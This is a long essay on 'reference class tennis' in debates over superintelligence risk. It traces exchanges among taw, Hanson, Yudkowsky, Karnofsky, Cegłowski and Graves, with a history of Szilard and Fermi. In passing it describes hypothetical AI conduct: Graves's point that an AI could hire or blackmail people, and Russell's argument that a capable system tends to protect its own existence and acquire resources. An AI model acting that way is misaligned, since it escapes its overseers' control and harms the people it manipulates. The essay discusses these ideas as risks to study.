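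Another commenter, Bongo, asked taw whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not but most carnivorous predators are. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, which makes that class even safer, but that animals bigger than oneself tend to be dangerous. The example is silly because everyone already knows what a bear can do, which is not true of a superintelligence.

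### A success rate of zero

On 8 January 2010, about six weeks after doubting that anyone could choose a reference class objectively, taw wrote a much more confident post. taw put belief in the Singularity (here, roughly, the arrival of superhuman AI and the upheaval it would bring) in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and described that class as huge, with a success rate of zero. taw also classed superhuman AI with beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, with promises of eternal life. taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which such things were highly probable, but doubted that they could. taw added that the post was partly a question about which situations are poorly suited to the outside view.

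Readers quickly proposed reference classes. Some pointed out that new worlds had arrived before, with the first humans, farming and the industrial revolution. Another suggested the class of shocking things that people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines or travelling to the planets. One reader showed that "singularity" can refer to two classes with opposite records. Nearly every theory of society has a singularity in the sense of a point beyond which it stops giving good predictions, but theories that predict a quantity will reach infinity in a finite time are nearly always wrong.

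Yudkowsky began his answer with a joke. He assigned all of taw's scepticism to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero too, and told taw to make the next move. In a further comment he said he didn't believe in reference class tennis. He repeated that the outside view requires past cases that closely resemble the new one, and added that a forecast twenty years ahead might have a hundred possible classes, so choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

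A record of no successful prophecies doesn't make success impossible, just as the lack of deaths among the forty roofers doesn't rule one out. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes as 1/(*n* + 2). After a hundred failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1 percent chance of coming true, which is small but not negligible if the subject is the end of the world. The rule also assumes that the next prophecy is like the earlier ones.

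Prophecies of human extinction are also guaranteed a success rate of zero, because nobody would be left to record a success. SilasBarta made this point in a comment on the 2009 post, and taw replied that most disasters come in all sizes. If a nuclear war that could destroy humanity were at all likely, taw argued, limited nuclear wars should be killing millions of people every couple of years. This reply works for wars and plagues but less well for a danger with no smaller version. Whether AI is such a danger depends largely on the speed of takeoff, since a slow takeoff would presumably give people lesser disasters to learn from.

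### Three classes and three forecasts

On 24 February 2010 Yudkowsky answered both taw and Hanson at length in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A conversation halter, in his vocabulary, is an argument that people use as a signal that the discussion should end there. He accepted that some discussions should end, for instance when replicated experiments have settled the matter. He denied that calling out "Outside View!" was a good enough reason. To show why, he set taw's class and Hanson's beside one of his own:

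| Proposed by | Reference class | Forecast | What people would say if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much happens | AI was like the apocalypse of Daniel |
| Hanson | Sudden accelerations in growth | The economy as a whole speeds up | AI was like the invention of agriculture |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in how design happens, namely the first life and the first human designers | One AI improves itself far beyond everything else | AI was like the origin of life |

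Yudkowsky argued that each comparison would look obviously right after the event but gave no help beforehand, when it was needed. He applied this criticism to his own reference class too. He wrote that self-improving AI would be neither the dawn of life nor the invention of agriculture, and that a similarity between things with so many differences may well not matter.

This is a good complaint, but it applies to more than analogies. When two theories predict different outcomes, each will look right if its outcome occurs. A theory of causes has an advantage only if it also predicts something that people can check sooner, and Yudkowsky said his causal reasoning gave only "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI would eventually improve itself explosively. When a commenter pressed him on "eventually", he said his estimate peaked 20 to 40 years ahead (2030 to 2050), with a long tail after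 that.

His other, stronger argument was that a forecaster is right to ignore a student's reasons for thinking the next assignment will be different, because hundreds of earlier cases have shown that such reasons are unreliable.

Yudkowsky separated two claims about AI that Hanson had treated as one. The first was an estimate of the next growth rate, which Yudkowsky found interesting but didn't accept. The second was that people who adjust this estimate in response to further arguments will probably make it worse. The only support he found for the second claim was the experiments on homework and shopping, which give no evidence on whether thinking about how an AI works internally makes forecasts worse.

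A commenter added evidence beyond homework by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts committed to one big idea did particularly badly. Yudkowsky said he had not read Tetlock's book. He was not surprised that political experts did poorly, since he thought their incentives were dreadful, but he suspected that someone had built the winning models after the fact. Tetlock's work extends the case for outside views well beyond students, but forecasts about the first superintelligence lack the many broadly similar past questions that political forecasters can use.

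Another commenter put the outside view into symbols, and this helps to locate the mistake. Let *f* be the process that will produce the outcome and *x* the circumstances in which it operates. The forecaster knows neither exactly. She places *f* in some family of processes and finds a large part of that family, *G*, whose members all give results within a range *R* as long as the circumstances lie in a set *Y*. If *p* is the probability that *x* is in *Y*, and *q* the probability that *f* is in *G*, then (if the two are independent)

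Pr(the outcome lies in *R*) ≥ *p* × *q*,

and the method is silent about the rest. With a student, the forecaster might be 95 percent sure that this is an ordinary term and 90 percent sure that the student is one of those who always finish at the last moment. That makes a late finish at least 85.5 percent likely, which is good enough for most bets.

The commenter warned against getting such a probability by picking any family one likes and counting the share of its members that behave as expected. In taw's class, the share of failures is 100 percent, but *q* is 100 percent only if AI is no different from a prophecy drawn at random from the class. The commenter also said that a forecaster may ignore the details of a case only when learning them would barely change *p* or *q* and the part left over is small. By this standard, taw could not ignore details about how an AI works, because they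 would affect whether it belongs with failed prophecies.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in the comments under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end discussion. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had kept discussing them long after his June 2008 post, and had never claimed that his one projection was all there was to say. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but maintained that he had done so in that post and that taw had done it more blatantly.

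Hanson also argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum rather than being opposites, and that they differ in their abstractions, the general terms a forecaster uses to group things. Outside views tend to use abstractions based on surface features that many people have found useful, and involve only a few steps of inference, while inside views use abstractions about inner workings and longer chains of inference. He thought the surface abstractions were usually better grounded than terms such as Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

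This exchange repeated the 2008 argument about hammers but went slightly further. Yudkowsky asked how anyone is supposed to continue after an opponent says that his own abstractions are closer to the surface and his reference class is therefore better. He proposed listing the underlying events without labels to see how much they imply about AI. He expected that farming would then seem to imply little. Hanson proposed that each side say what its abstractions leave out, why that is acceptable in this case, and how well other people had done when they used those abstractions. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with that framing.

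Yudkowsky was still bothered by Hanson's explanation that people cling to the inside view because it shows off their knowledge and abilities. He thought this made it slightly shameful to bring up details. Hanson said he had meant that people rely on the inside view too much, not that they shouldn't explore it. Yudkowsky found that barely better, since people could then discuss his arguments but would lose standing if they believed them. A third commenter reasonably defended Hanson, arguing that you can tell an opponent which evidence you expect to find weak without refusing to hear it.

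Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about aliens. Hanson had written that many people who broadcast messages into space expect any aliens advanced enough to harm us to be peaceful. He thought the obvious outside view was the record of past contacts, presumably between human societies, which gives reason to worry. Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily note that the stars seem not to have been consumed and conclude that any aliens within radio range are environmentalists, or plot how contacts have become more peaceful as the parties' technology improved and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson used roughly this reasoning to expect that AIs would trade with humans, and asked why the trend should hold for AIs but not for aliens.

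Hanson conceded that the uneaten stars were also evidence, but called it weak. Someone else guessed that we would have about a 99 percent chance of detecting star-eating aliens if they lived within range, and a 1 percent chance of wrongly thinking we had detected them if they didn't. Uneaten stars would then count 99 to 1 against such aliens, which is strong evidence. But the 99 percent depends on assumptions about how quickly aliens eat stars and how long ago they started, so the argument was again about causes. The estimate also didn't address whether aliens who don't eat stars would spare us.

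Yudkowsky concluded from the episode that people search for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold, then call it the outside view, which hides the reasoning that led them there. This claim about how people behave can be tested. Under taw's 2009 post, Hanson had suggested that somebody collect past disputes, code each for features such as those taw had named, and see which rules of thumb had picked the winner. A commenter made a similar suggestion in 2010 but admitted to having no time to do the work.

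Yudkowsky saw several ways such a study could go wrong. Researchers might pick famous cases, which are famous because they broke with the past. Supporters of the outside view could choose a reference class in hindsight that gave the right answer, and supporters of the inside view could pick out the one person among many who had guessed correctly. He therefore wanted both sides to say beforehand what they expected the study to find. He predicted that people who appealed to historical similarities would disagree with each other, as taw and Hanson had.

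### Google Maps

In 2012 the phrase came up in a dispute with more practical stakes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer. He complained, among other things, that the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person who decides what to do. His main example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way or could easily do so, and that advanced AI probably would too. Much of the danger Yudkowsky feared came from AI systems acting on their own goals, so the size of the risk depended heavily on whether Karnofsky was right.

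Yudkowsky's most effective answer accepted software as the reference class but disputed how much of it waits for human approval. He pointed out that most software acts on its own. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that show them suggestions because those are the ones they look at. Both men could check how much software acts on its own, so a dispute over a reference class need not turn into reference class tennis.

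Yudkowsky also made a causal argument. If an advanced AI recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, he argued, no human could work out whether the protein would fold as predicted, so the person nominally in charge would have to take the advice on faith. Karnofsky replied that he could not follow Google Maps's calculations either, but the map on the screen let him understand the route and the reasons for it. Developers had repeatedly built such displays, and he asked why they would be unable to do the same for AI. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose predictions would be much harder to explain.

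He then objected to the form of the conversation. Discussions that run "X is like Y, and Y does Z, so X will do Z" usually end, he said, in reference class tennis, or in "I'm taking my reference class and going home". (The second name seems to be newer.) Hanson's favourite reference class was farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's was technologies that improve exponentially and benefit everyone, and the programmer Perry Metzger's was evolution, with violent competition continuing for ever. By contrast, he said, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom could make progress because they would propose a particular design and talk through what it would do, even though Bostrom was more hopeful than he was about AI systems that only answer questions.

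Karnofsky answered mildly that they seemed to differ about how best to do what Yudkowsky called reference class tennis, and about how useful it could be. He asked for examples of software that developers had to prove safe before running. Another commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, where failures have serious consequences. This narrower class of software had a different lesson, arguably a more relevant one because the argument was about a technology that might be catastrophic. Somebody else added that a cipher can be insecure even if a hundred researchers have checked its security proof, because real computers leak information in ways the proof doesn't cover, such as through how long a calculation takes.

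### A definition in three parts

One reader thought that Yudkowsky was playing the game himself. By insisting on low-level details, the reader said, he had put AI in the class of things that people reason about best when they ignore how similar things turned out, and so had scored an ace while pretending not to play. Yudkowsky retorted that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. He then set out what he meant. In reference class tennis,

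1. there are many possible classes, and everyone in the argument has a different favourite;
2. the new thing obviously differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, if they form a natural category at all and nobody picked them in hindsight because their outcomes suited the conclusion;
3. the person who cites the class does so in a way that tries to shut down any argument against the comparison.

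Yudkowsky applied the definition to Karnofsky when challenged, and it also fits Hanson and Yudkowsky to varying degrees.

| Condition | Karnofsky: tools like Google Maps | Hanson: accelerations in growth | Yudkowsky: changes in how design happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival favourites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI is the odd one out | Probably | Disputed | Hard to say with two members |
| Used to shut down argument | Barely | In one post, according to Yudkowsky | No, he disowned the class |

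Yudkowsky thought it obvious that Karnofsky favoured a rival reference class, since he could recall nobody else who had suggested that class to the Institute. He was confident that AI was the odd one out, because Google Maps and the review site Yelp resemble each other far more than either resembles a superintelligence, but he called this a legitimate point of dispute. He also saw small, forgivable signs that Karnofsky was shutting down argument. Even that seems harsh, given that Karnofsky kept asking for counterexamples. If all three conditions are necessary, Karnofsky was hardly playing reference class tennis.

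Hanson's case shows a defect in the second condition. Brain growth, hunting, farming and industry differ so much from one another that AI does not clearly stand out among them. The more the members of a class differ, the more easily a new case passes the test, even though such a class is usually a poor guide. The remark about natural categories is meant to exclude these classes, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's class, since he chose its two members because they were enormous breaks with the past.

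The most careful objection came from a commenter who had often sided with Yudkowsky and liked using the phrase. The commenter said that under this definition, playing reference class tennis always meant reasoning badly, and there was no name for using past cases well. Karnofsky had plainly taken the phrase as a neutral label for arguing from past cases, and if he had known the definition, he might reasonably have felt insulted and stopped talking to the Institute. Another reader was surprised that anyone had taken the phrase as anything but a slur, and added that slurs about arguments are sometimes justified.

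The objection is right that the phrase, so defined, is an accusation, but it can still be useful. "Straw man" is also an accusation, and the person who makes it can be asked to prove it. Yudkowsky in effect accepted this when he asked which of the three conditions his critic disputed. But making the accusation takes much less time than proving it, so the phrase can end a discussion as easily as "Outside View!" can. A commenter had already observed in 2010 that calling something a conversation-halter very often halts the conversation.

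The reader who complained of an ace was half right. Reasoning about how a machine works is not a way of choosing a reference class. But Yudkowsky also claimed that such reasoning is the better method for questions like this one, and the natural evidence for that claim would be its record on similar questions. Plato raises the same difficulty in Yudkowsky's own dialogue. In 2009, taw had asked for evidence that the weak inside view does considerably better than chance, and Hanson said that he was sceptical too and would defer to systematic data.

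### Tennis and the older problem

Reference class tennis is different from the reference class problem that Venn described in the nineteenth century, though the two are easily confused. That problem concerns probability, and an insurer working alone with a table of death rates can face it without having made a mistake. Reference class tennis is a way of arguing between at least two people who each prefer a different class. One LessWrong commenter illustrated the difference with films. Asking which class a dangerous AI most resembles is an ordinary question, but if one person says that it is like *The Terminator* and another that it is like *The Matrix*, they are playing tennis.

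The reference class problem makes reference class tennis possible, since nobody could play if every case belonged to only one class. But people can face the problem without playing the game, for example by agreeing on a class before they know what answer it gives, as taw recommended. Solving the problem would not necessarily end the game, because someone who wants a particular answer can ignore even a good rule for choosing a class.

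Two commenters on taw's 2009 post traced the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. One of them, cousin_it, passed on a simple remedy, which was to use the overlap of the proposed classes as a smaller and more relevant class. This works well for Bongo's bear, because large carnivorous land mammals are dangerous and there are plenty of them. For AI it fails in the same way as the insurer's narrowest class, because hardly anything in history was at once a long-prophesied new world, a jump in the growth rate, a piece of software and a change in how design happens.

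## Superintelligence and its sceptics, 2014–2017, on doomsday cults and ignored physicists

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the dispute to a much wider public in 2014. Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion could well happen and would be dangerous, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes him comparing people facing one to "small children playing with a bomb". That year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk said that AI could be our biggest existential threat. A writer in Prospect saw little reason to believe either man, since neither was an expert on AI. That objection did not apply to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI systems beneficial, and thousands of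 people signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

Some sceptics turned to religion to explain why so many clever people were worried about AI. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that technical people who had rejected religion were re-creating its superstitions, with a superior machine in place of the deity and its arrival in place of the end of days. He objected to this myth, rather than to the algorithms, because it hid the people behind them. Translation programs depended on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who weren't paid for them, while most of the money went to whoever ran the biggest computers. Lanier compared those owners to a priesthood that prospers from other people's service to a god. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian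 Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a well-known geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

### Strangers in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the most elaborate version of the comparison in a very funny talk at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He posted it on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Boing Boing (2016) soon recommended the talk as an account of an irrational and potentially harmful belief system.

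Cegłowski began with an unfounded fear from 1945. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated whether such a reaction could sustain itself and concluded that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust this answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

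He then explained why he distrusted his own reaction to Bostrom's book. As a young man in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies and the paranormal, and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was very easy to persuade. The blogger Scott Alexander had noticed something similar when he read several crackpot histories in a row. Each convinced him, although they contradicted one another.

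Cegłowski imagined people in funny robes coming to your door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you question them about the UFO, and after an hour they may have completely convinced you. If you take the outside view, you notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult.

Cegłowski's householder judges the visitors by what they are like, which differs somewhat from the outside view that Kahneman and Tversky described, where a forecaster looks up how similar cases turned out. The householder presumably knows that such groups have always been wrong before, but Cegłowski didn't list past cults or count their failures. In the 2010 post, taw had at least given a success rate, which was zero. The historical class behind the comparison is millenarianism, the belief that the world is about to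 change completely.

### Cats, emus and paper clips

Cegłowski kept his arguments about AI separate from his arguments about the people who fear it, which makes the talk easier to assess than most polemics. Matthew Graves answered both sets of arguments in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Cegłowski's eleven arguments about AI itself follow, with Graves's replies.

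| Cegłowski | Graves |
|---|---|
| Nobody can define intelligence, so we don't know that it can be maximised. | The case survives without the word. Some abilities help with almost every problem. |
| Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would also have only words. | An AI with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. |
| Even Einstein would have to use force on the cat. | People are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats. |
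| Emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army in the 1930s. | Repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, as rats have found. |
| We can't build a secure webcam, so we won't build a flawless moral code. | Then we should design AI systems that don't need one. |
| Complex minds probably have complex motives. | A corporation can pursue profit in very complex ways. Complex motives need not be kind ones. |
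| AI succeeds by feeding data to simple networks, which have no part to improve recursively. | Perhaps, but that is no reason to postpone safety research. |
| The cleverest person he knew lay around playing video games. | Developers profit from ambitious systems, so lazy ones would take deliberate work. |
| Nobody can become a great surgeon by operating on his own brain. | A program can patch itself or write an improved copy. |
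| Children need years of experience before they are intelligent. | Software can learn from many people's experience at once. |
| The best chip designers could not make chips on a desert island. | Machines can copy skills to one another, so one rack could hold villages of Einsteins. |

Graves used a calculation to support the point about experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years handles 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's data would therefore have some 50,000 years of medical experience. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that a system learns as much from the record of a visit as a doctor learns from the visit itself.

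Cegłowski and Graves sometimes argued by comparison even here. Their exchange over emus and rats is a small game of reference class tennis, and Graves argues better when he explains how a program without a body could get things done. Cegłowski's remark about data and simple networks described the AI of 2016 accurately. It counts against the idea of a program rewriting its own source code, but less against AI systems that speed up progress by helping researchers.

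Two of Cegłowski's arguments also seem to support the people he was criticising. If programmers can't build anything securely, that is a reason to doubt that they will make a superintelligence safe, rather than that one would be dangerous. He also compared our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The Los Alamos physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere because their theory was good, but nobody with an alchemist's understanding of minds could do a similarly reassuring calculation for AI.

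### What a resemblance can show

Cegłowski introduced his second group of arguments by asking what kind of person these beliefs turn you into. He said believers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and conclude that nothing else matters, not even poverty in California. They come to think that a few clever men must save the world, or should take it over before a machine does. They want to collect everyone's data, and some of them call other people "non-player characters", a video game term for background characters.

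These may be good reasons to dislike a movement, but most of them concern the effects of a belief, and a true belief can have bad effects. Graves used the example of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, to argue that how much we spend on nuclear security shouldn't depend on whether Szilard had an attractive temperament.

Cegłowski's "Religion 2.0" argument comes closer to addressing whether the claims about AI are true. He said that the imagined AI is omnipotent and omniscient, that it will be either a benevolent God or the Devil, and that it offers immortality in four ways. He added that believers say people must act at once, and that they need money. Graves replied that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at their arguments and results to see which can do it.

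He answered the other objections more briefly. He granted that our own time is unlikely to be pivotal, but replied that pivotal times have existed and cited Hanson's list of transitions. He said a person can worry about AI without believing in nanotechnology, galactic colonies or a simulated universe. He thought people could understand how machines solve problems even if consciousness remained a mystery. He answered the charge that the field rewards crazy ideas by observing that researchers took more interest in Bostrom than in the more extravagant Ray Kurzweil. He conceded most to the complaint that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", agreeing that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. MIRI's partial remedy was to state its ideas precisely enough for critics to find the mistakes.

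Graves also proposed judging any argument's usefulness by whether it works better against false claims than against true ones. You can mock a clown as easily for saying that 2 + 2 = 4 as for saying that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second claim implies that 0 = 1.

Bayes' theorem makes the test exact. If T is the claim that a warning is true and R is some way in which the people giving it resemble a cult, then

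Pr(T | R) / Pr(not T | R) = Pr(T) / Pr(not T) × Pr(R | T) / Pr(R | not T).

How much a resemblance to doomsday cults matters depends on how much more common the shared trait is among groups with false warnings than among groups with true ones. In an invented example, a listener gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that the group expels members who ask questions, which she would expect of half the groups with false warnings and a tenth of those with true ones. The odds fall to 1 to 45, or about 2 percent. If she learns instead that the group says time is short and asks for donations, the odds barely change, because she would expect that of nearly every group of either sort.

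Much of Cegłowski's list is uninformative, because anyone who had discovered a real and urgent danger to everybody would also talk about urgency and the fate of the world, and would probably ask for money. The machine resembles a god because it is supposed to be extremely powerful. The promise of immortality is more informative. It gives people a motive to believe without good grounds, so the number and intelligence of the believers should impress us less. But that motive explains the hope for a kind superintelligence better than the expectation that one will kill us.

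Graves accepted that surface appearances count for something at first, but argued that they lose most of their weight once you have heard the arguments. That is true for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski's complaint was that he couldn't. If a man finds 90 percent of true stories convincing and 80 percent of false ones, being convinced multiplies his odds that a story is true by only 9/8, so he has good reason to keep considering surface appearances. Cegłowski's talk needs the same caution, because he said he was retelling Bostrom's scenario as a caricature to "vaccinate" his audience against it, and ridicule can make people resist true ideas as well as false ones.

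Graves's other objection was that a crude outside view must reject every "first". Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, and anyone who relied on that record would have bet against the Wright brothers and lost. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the same claim would have been false for almost everyone else in history. A sceptic could reply that dismissing a thousand such people means being wrong only once. Graves thought that acceptable when experiments are cheap and fatal when they aren't, so his answer depends on the stakes. But Cegłowski had called multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities the hallmark of AI alarmism, and comparisons with robed cultists or the Wright brothers can't establish whether the probability is tiny.

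Graves ended with five propositions, and said that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them:

1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
3. It can also feed self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
4. Companies have strong incentives to build autonomous systems that maximise a set goal.
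5. Human empathy and restraint rely partly on special features of the brain that a general problem-solver could do without.

These are cruxes, questions whose answers would change his mind about the main issue, and none concerns what believers are like. Hanson had derived a doubling time of weeks from his growth eras without expecting catastrophe, so the third proposition alone can't establish the case.

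### Moonshine

Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a reply to Lanier's essay, had put forward a rival set of precedents in November 2014. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, described hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as the merest moonshine. Szilard had the idea of a neutron chain reaction the next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that superhuman AI might be centuries away. Russell answered that an authority may call something impossible only hours before someone has the insight that makes it possible.

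Russell said that this did not prove AI would be a disaster. He used the example for little more than to show that authorities can be badly wrong about what is impossible, and one counterexample is enough for that. His case for danger was a causal argument that a system told to optimise a few quantities will often push others to extreme values, including some that people may care about. A capable system will also tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it to finish its task. In a later interview, *Defining Intelligence*, Russell doubted that AI could repeat the leap of 1933, because it needed more than one breakthrough.

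In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that there would be no clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, was near. Some researchers wanted to wait for such a sign before working on AGI's dangers. Yudkowsky thought none would come because experts often think an invention is decades away when it is almost here. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was in charge when it did. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi had also said in 1940 that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the citation.

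Two remarks cannot show how often experts make this mistake, and people presumably remember Wright's because he went on to fly. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He wrote that people had also called flight decades away when it *was* decades away, and that an expert who can't see how to do something will say "fifty years" in either case. If so, the statement tells us little about the date, but to show that, he would need to know how often experts say it shortly before a breakthrough and how often long before one. Lanier's essay is a reminder that experts also err in the other direction, since AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much and then lost their funding.

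Yudkowsky cited better evidence, a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. The respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A randomly chosen group answered a similar question about automating every occupation and gave a figure of 121 years. A commenter pointed out that this group had first given dates for several specific occupations, which may have pushed the last answer later. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked can't be based on a very reliable model.

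### Szilard and Fermi in the record

Katja Grace, who also led that survey, had already checked the story of Szilard in a 72-page case study. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, with a note that nobody had independently vetted them. Szilard foresaw that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would have thousands of times the force of any weapon then in use, and that such bombs might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany. But his foresight achieved less than the popular story suggests.

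Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. His purpose is unclear, but the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined and several governments started nuclear programmes. Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

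Szilard is also a poor example of an ignored expert. He and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and his government set up a committee. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits their letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, but Grace found that the committee did not appear to have caused the bomb programme's later acceleration. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes three years of poor management and scarce resources. The head of the programme filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists, and work picked up only after the physicist Mark Oliphant visited. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study arguing more broadly that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb.

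Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction about sixteen hours after Rutherford's remark, but in 1933 he could not name a suitable process for one. A chain reaction requires nuclei that release more neutrons than they absorb. Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, only in December 1938. The first reactor ran nine years after Rutherford spoke, and the first bomb exploded after twelve.

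By Ord's rough count, two people foresaw the chain reaction before fission was discovered, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Once the news was out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Foresight was therefore very rare before physicists knew about fission and common among the leading ones afterwards. Ida Noddack had suggested fission itself in 1934, without proof. Writers on AI seldom mention her, even though she was right and her colleagues overlooked her.

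Fermi's scepticism seems more reasonable here than in Yudkowsky's account. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf. Fermi said "Nuts!", then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote, and for a weapon of that kind he was surely right. But events to which a good forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so the outcome does not show that Fermi's figure was foolish. Fermi also tested the idea. Byers's *Fermi and Szilard* describes how the two men worked together at Columbia in 1939 and 1940 to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible, although Fermi doubted that it would lead to a bomb.

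Szilard also raised a false alarm. He feared that Germany was building a bomb, but as *Are you really in a race?* points out, the Nazi government decided against a full-scale project in 1942. A record of warnings would have to count him as right once and largely wrong once. Ord advises treating the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, which may alert us to dangers but can't be used as a map.

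### Counting prophecies and warnings

A base rate needs a denominator, the total number of cases, and neither side had one. The millenarian class looks well documented because a failed prophecy with a date attached is easy to record. No human action stopped the UFOs from landing, so those failures are fair evidence against the prophets. Warnings about technology are harder to score, because people may act on them. Suppose that experts give 100 warnings of catastrophe, with these invented results:

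| | People act in time | Nobody acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 25 (no catastrophe) | 15 (catastrophe) | 40 |
| The danger is not real | 20 (no catastrophe) | 40 (no catastrophe) | 60 |

Suppose experts give 100 warnings of catastrophe, of which 60 are false alarms, 25 lead people to prevent the catastrophe, and 15 are followed by it. A sceptic who counts only the catastrophes that happened will conclude that 15 percent of the warnings were right, when 40 percent were. Someone who starts with the disasters and looks for people who predicted them will find 15 experts, all of them right. To correct the sceptic's figure, a historian would have to tell the 25 successful warnings from the 60 false alarms, which look much the same from outside because no catastrophe followed. Grace wrote 72 pages, largely about one man, and could say only that he "probably" slowed the German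 bomb.

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both veterans of the White House National Security Council, tried to find a way to recognise sound warnings in advance. The title refers to Cassandra, the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to Shelf Awareness (2017), the book studies seven people or groups who foresaw disasters accurately. Because it starts with disasters that happened, one would expect all seven warnings to be accurate. These cases may show why officials ignore good warnings, but learning to tell good warnings from bad ones requires studying the bad ones too.

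In a talk that MIT News covered, Clarke said that genuine Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and that nobody can. This is a sensible test for warnings of a flood or a financial fraud, where there are data to check. It works less well for superintelligence. Graves himself called the difficulty of testing predictions a huge problem, and the visitors in robes could say just as truthfully that nobody had disproved their UFO. Clarke also described "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of dismissing a danger because it has never happened before. People do have this habit, but most of the unprecedented disasters that people have imagined still haven't happened.

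Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits the authors with choosing better-than-average warnings to investigate, but doubts that they explained how they chose them. They counted AI among the current warnings that officials were not heeding. In Big Think's *3 Dire Warnings That Could Stop Global Catastrophe*, Clarke named three developments that might change the world: AI that writes better software than people can, gene editing, and robots that take people's jobs. The authors' judgement carries some weight because both had spent years assessing threats for the government, but it rests on their experience rather than their method.

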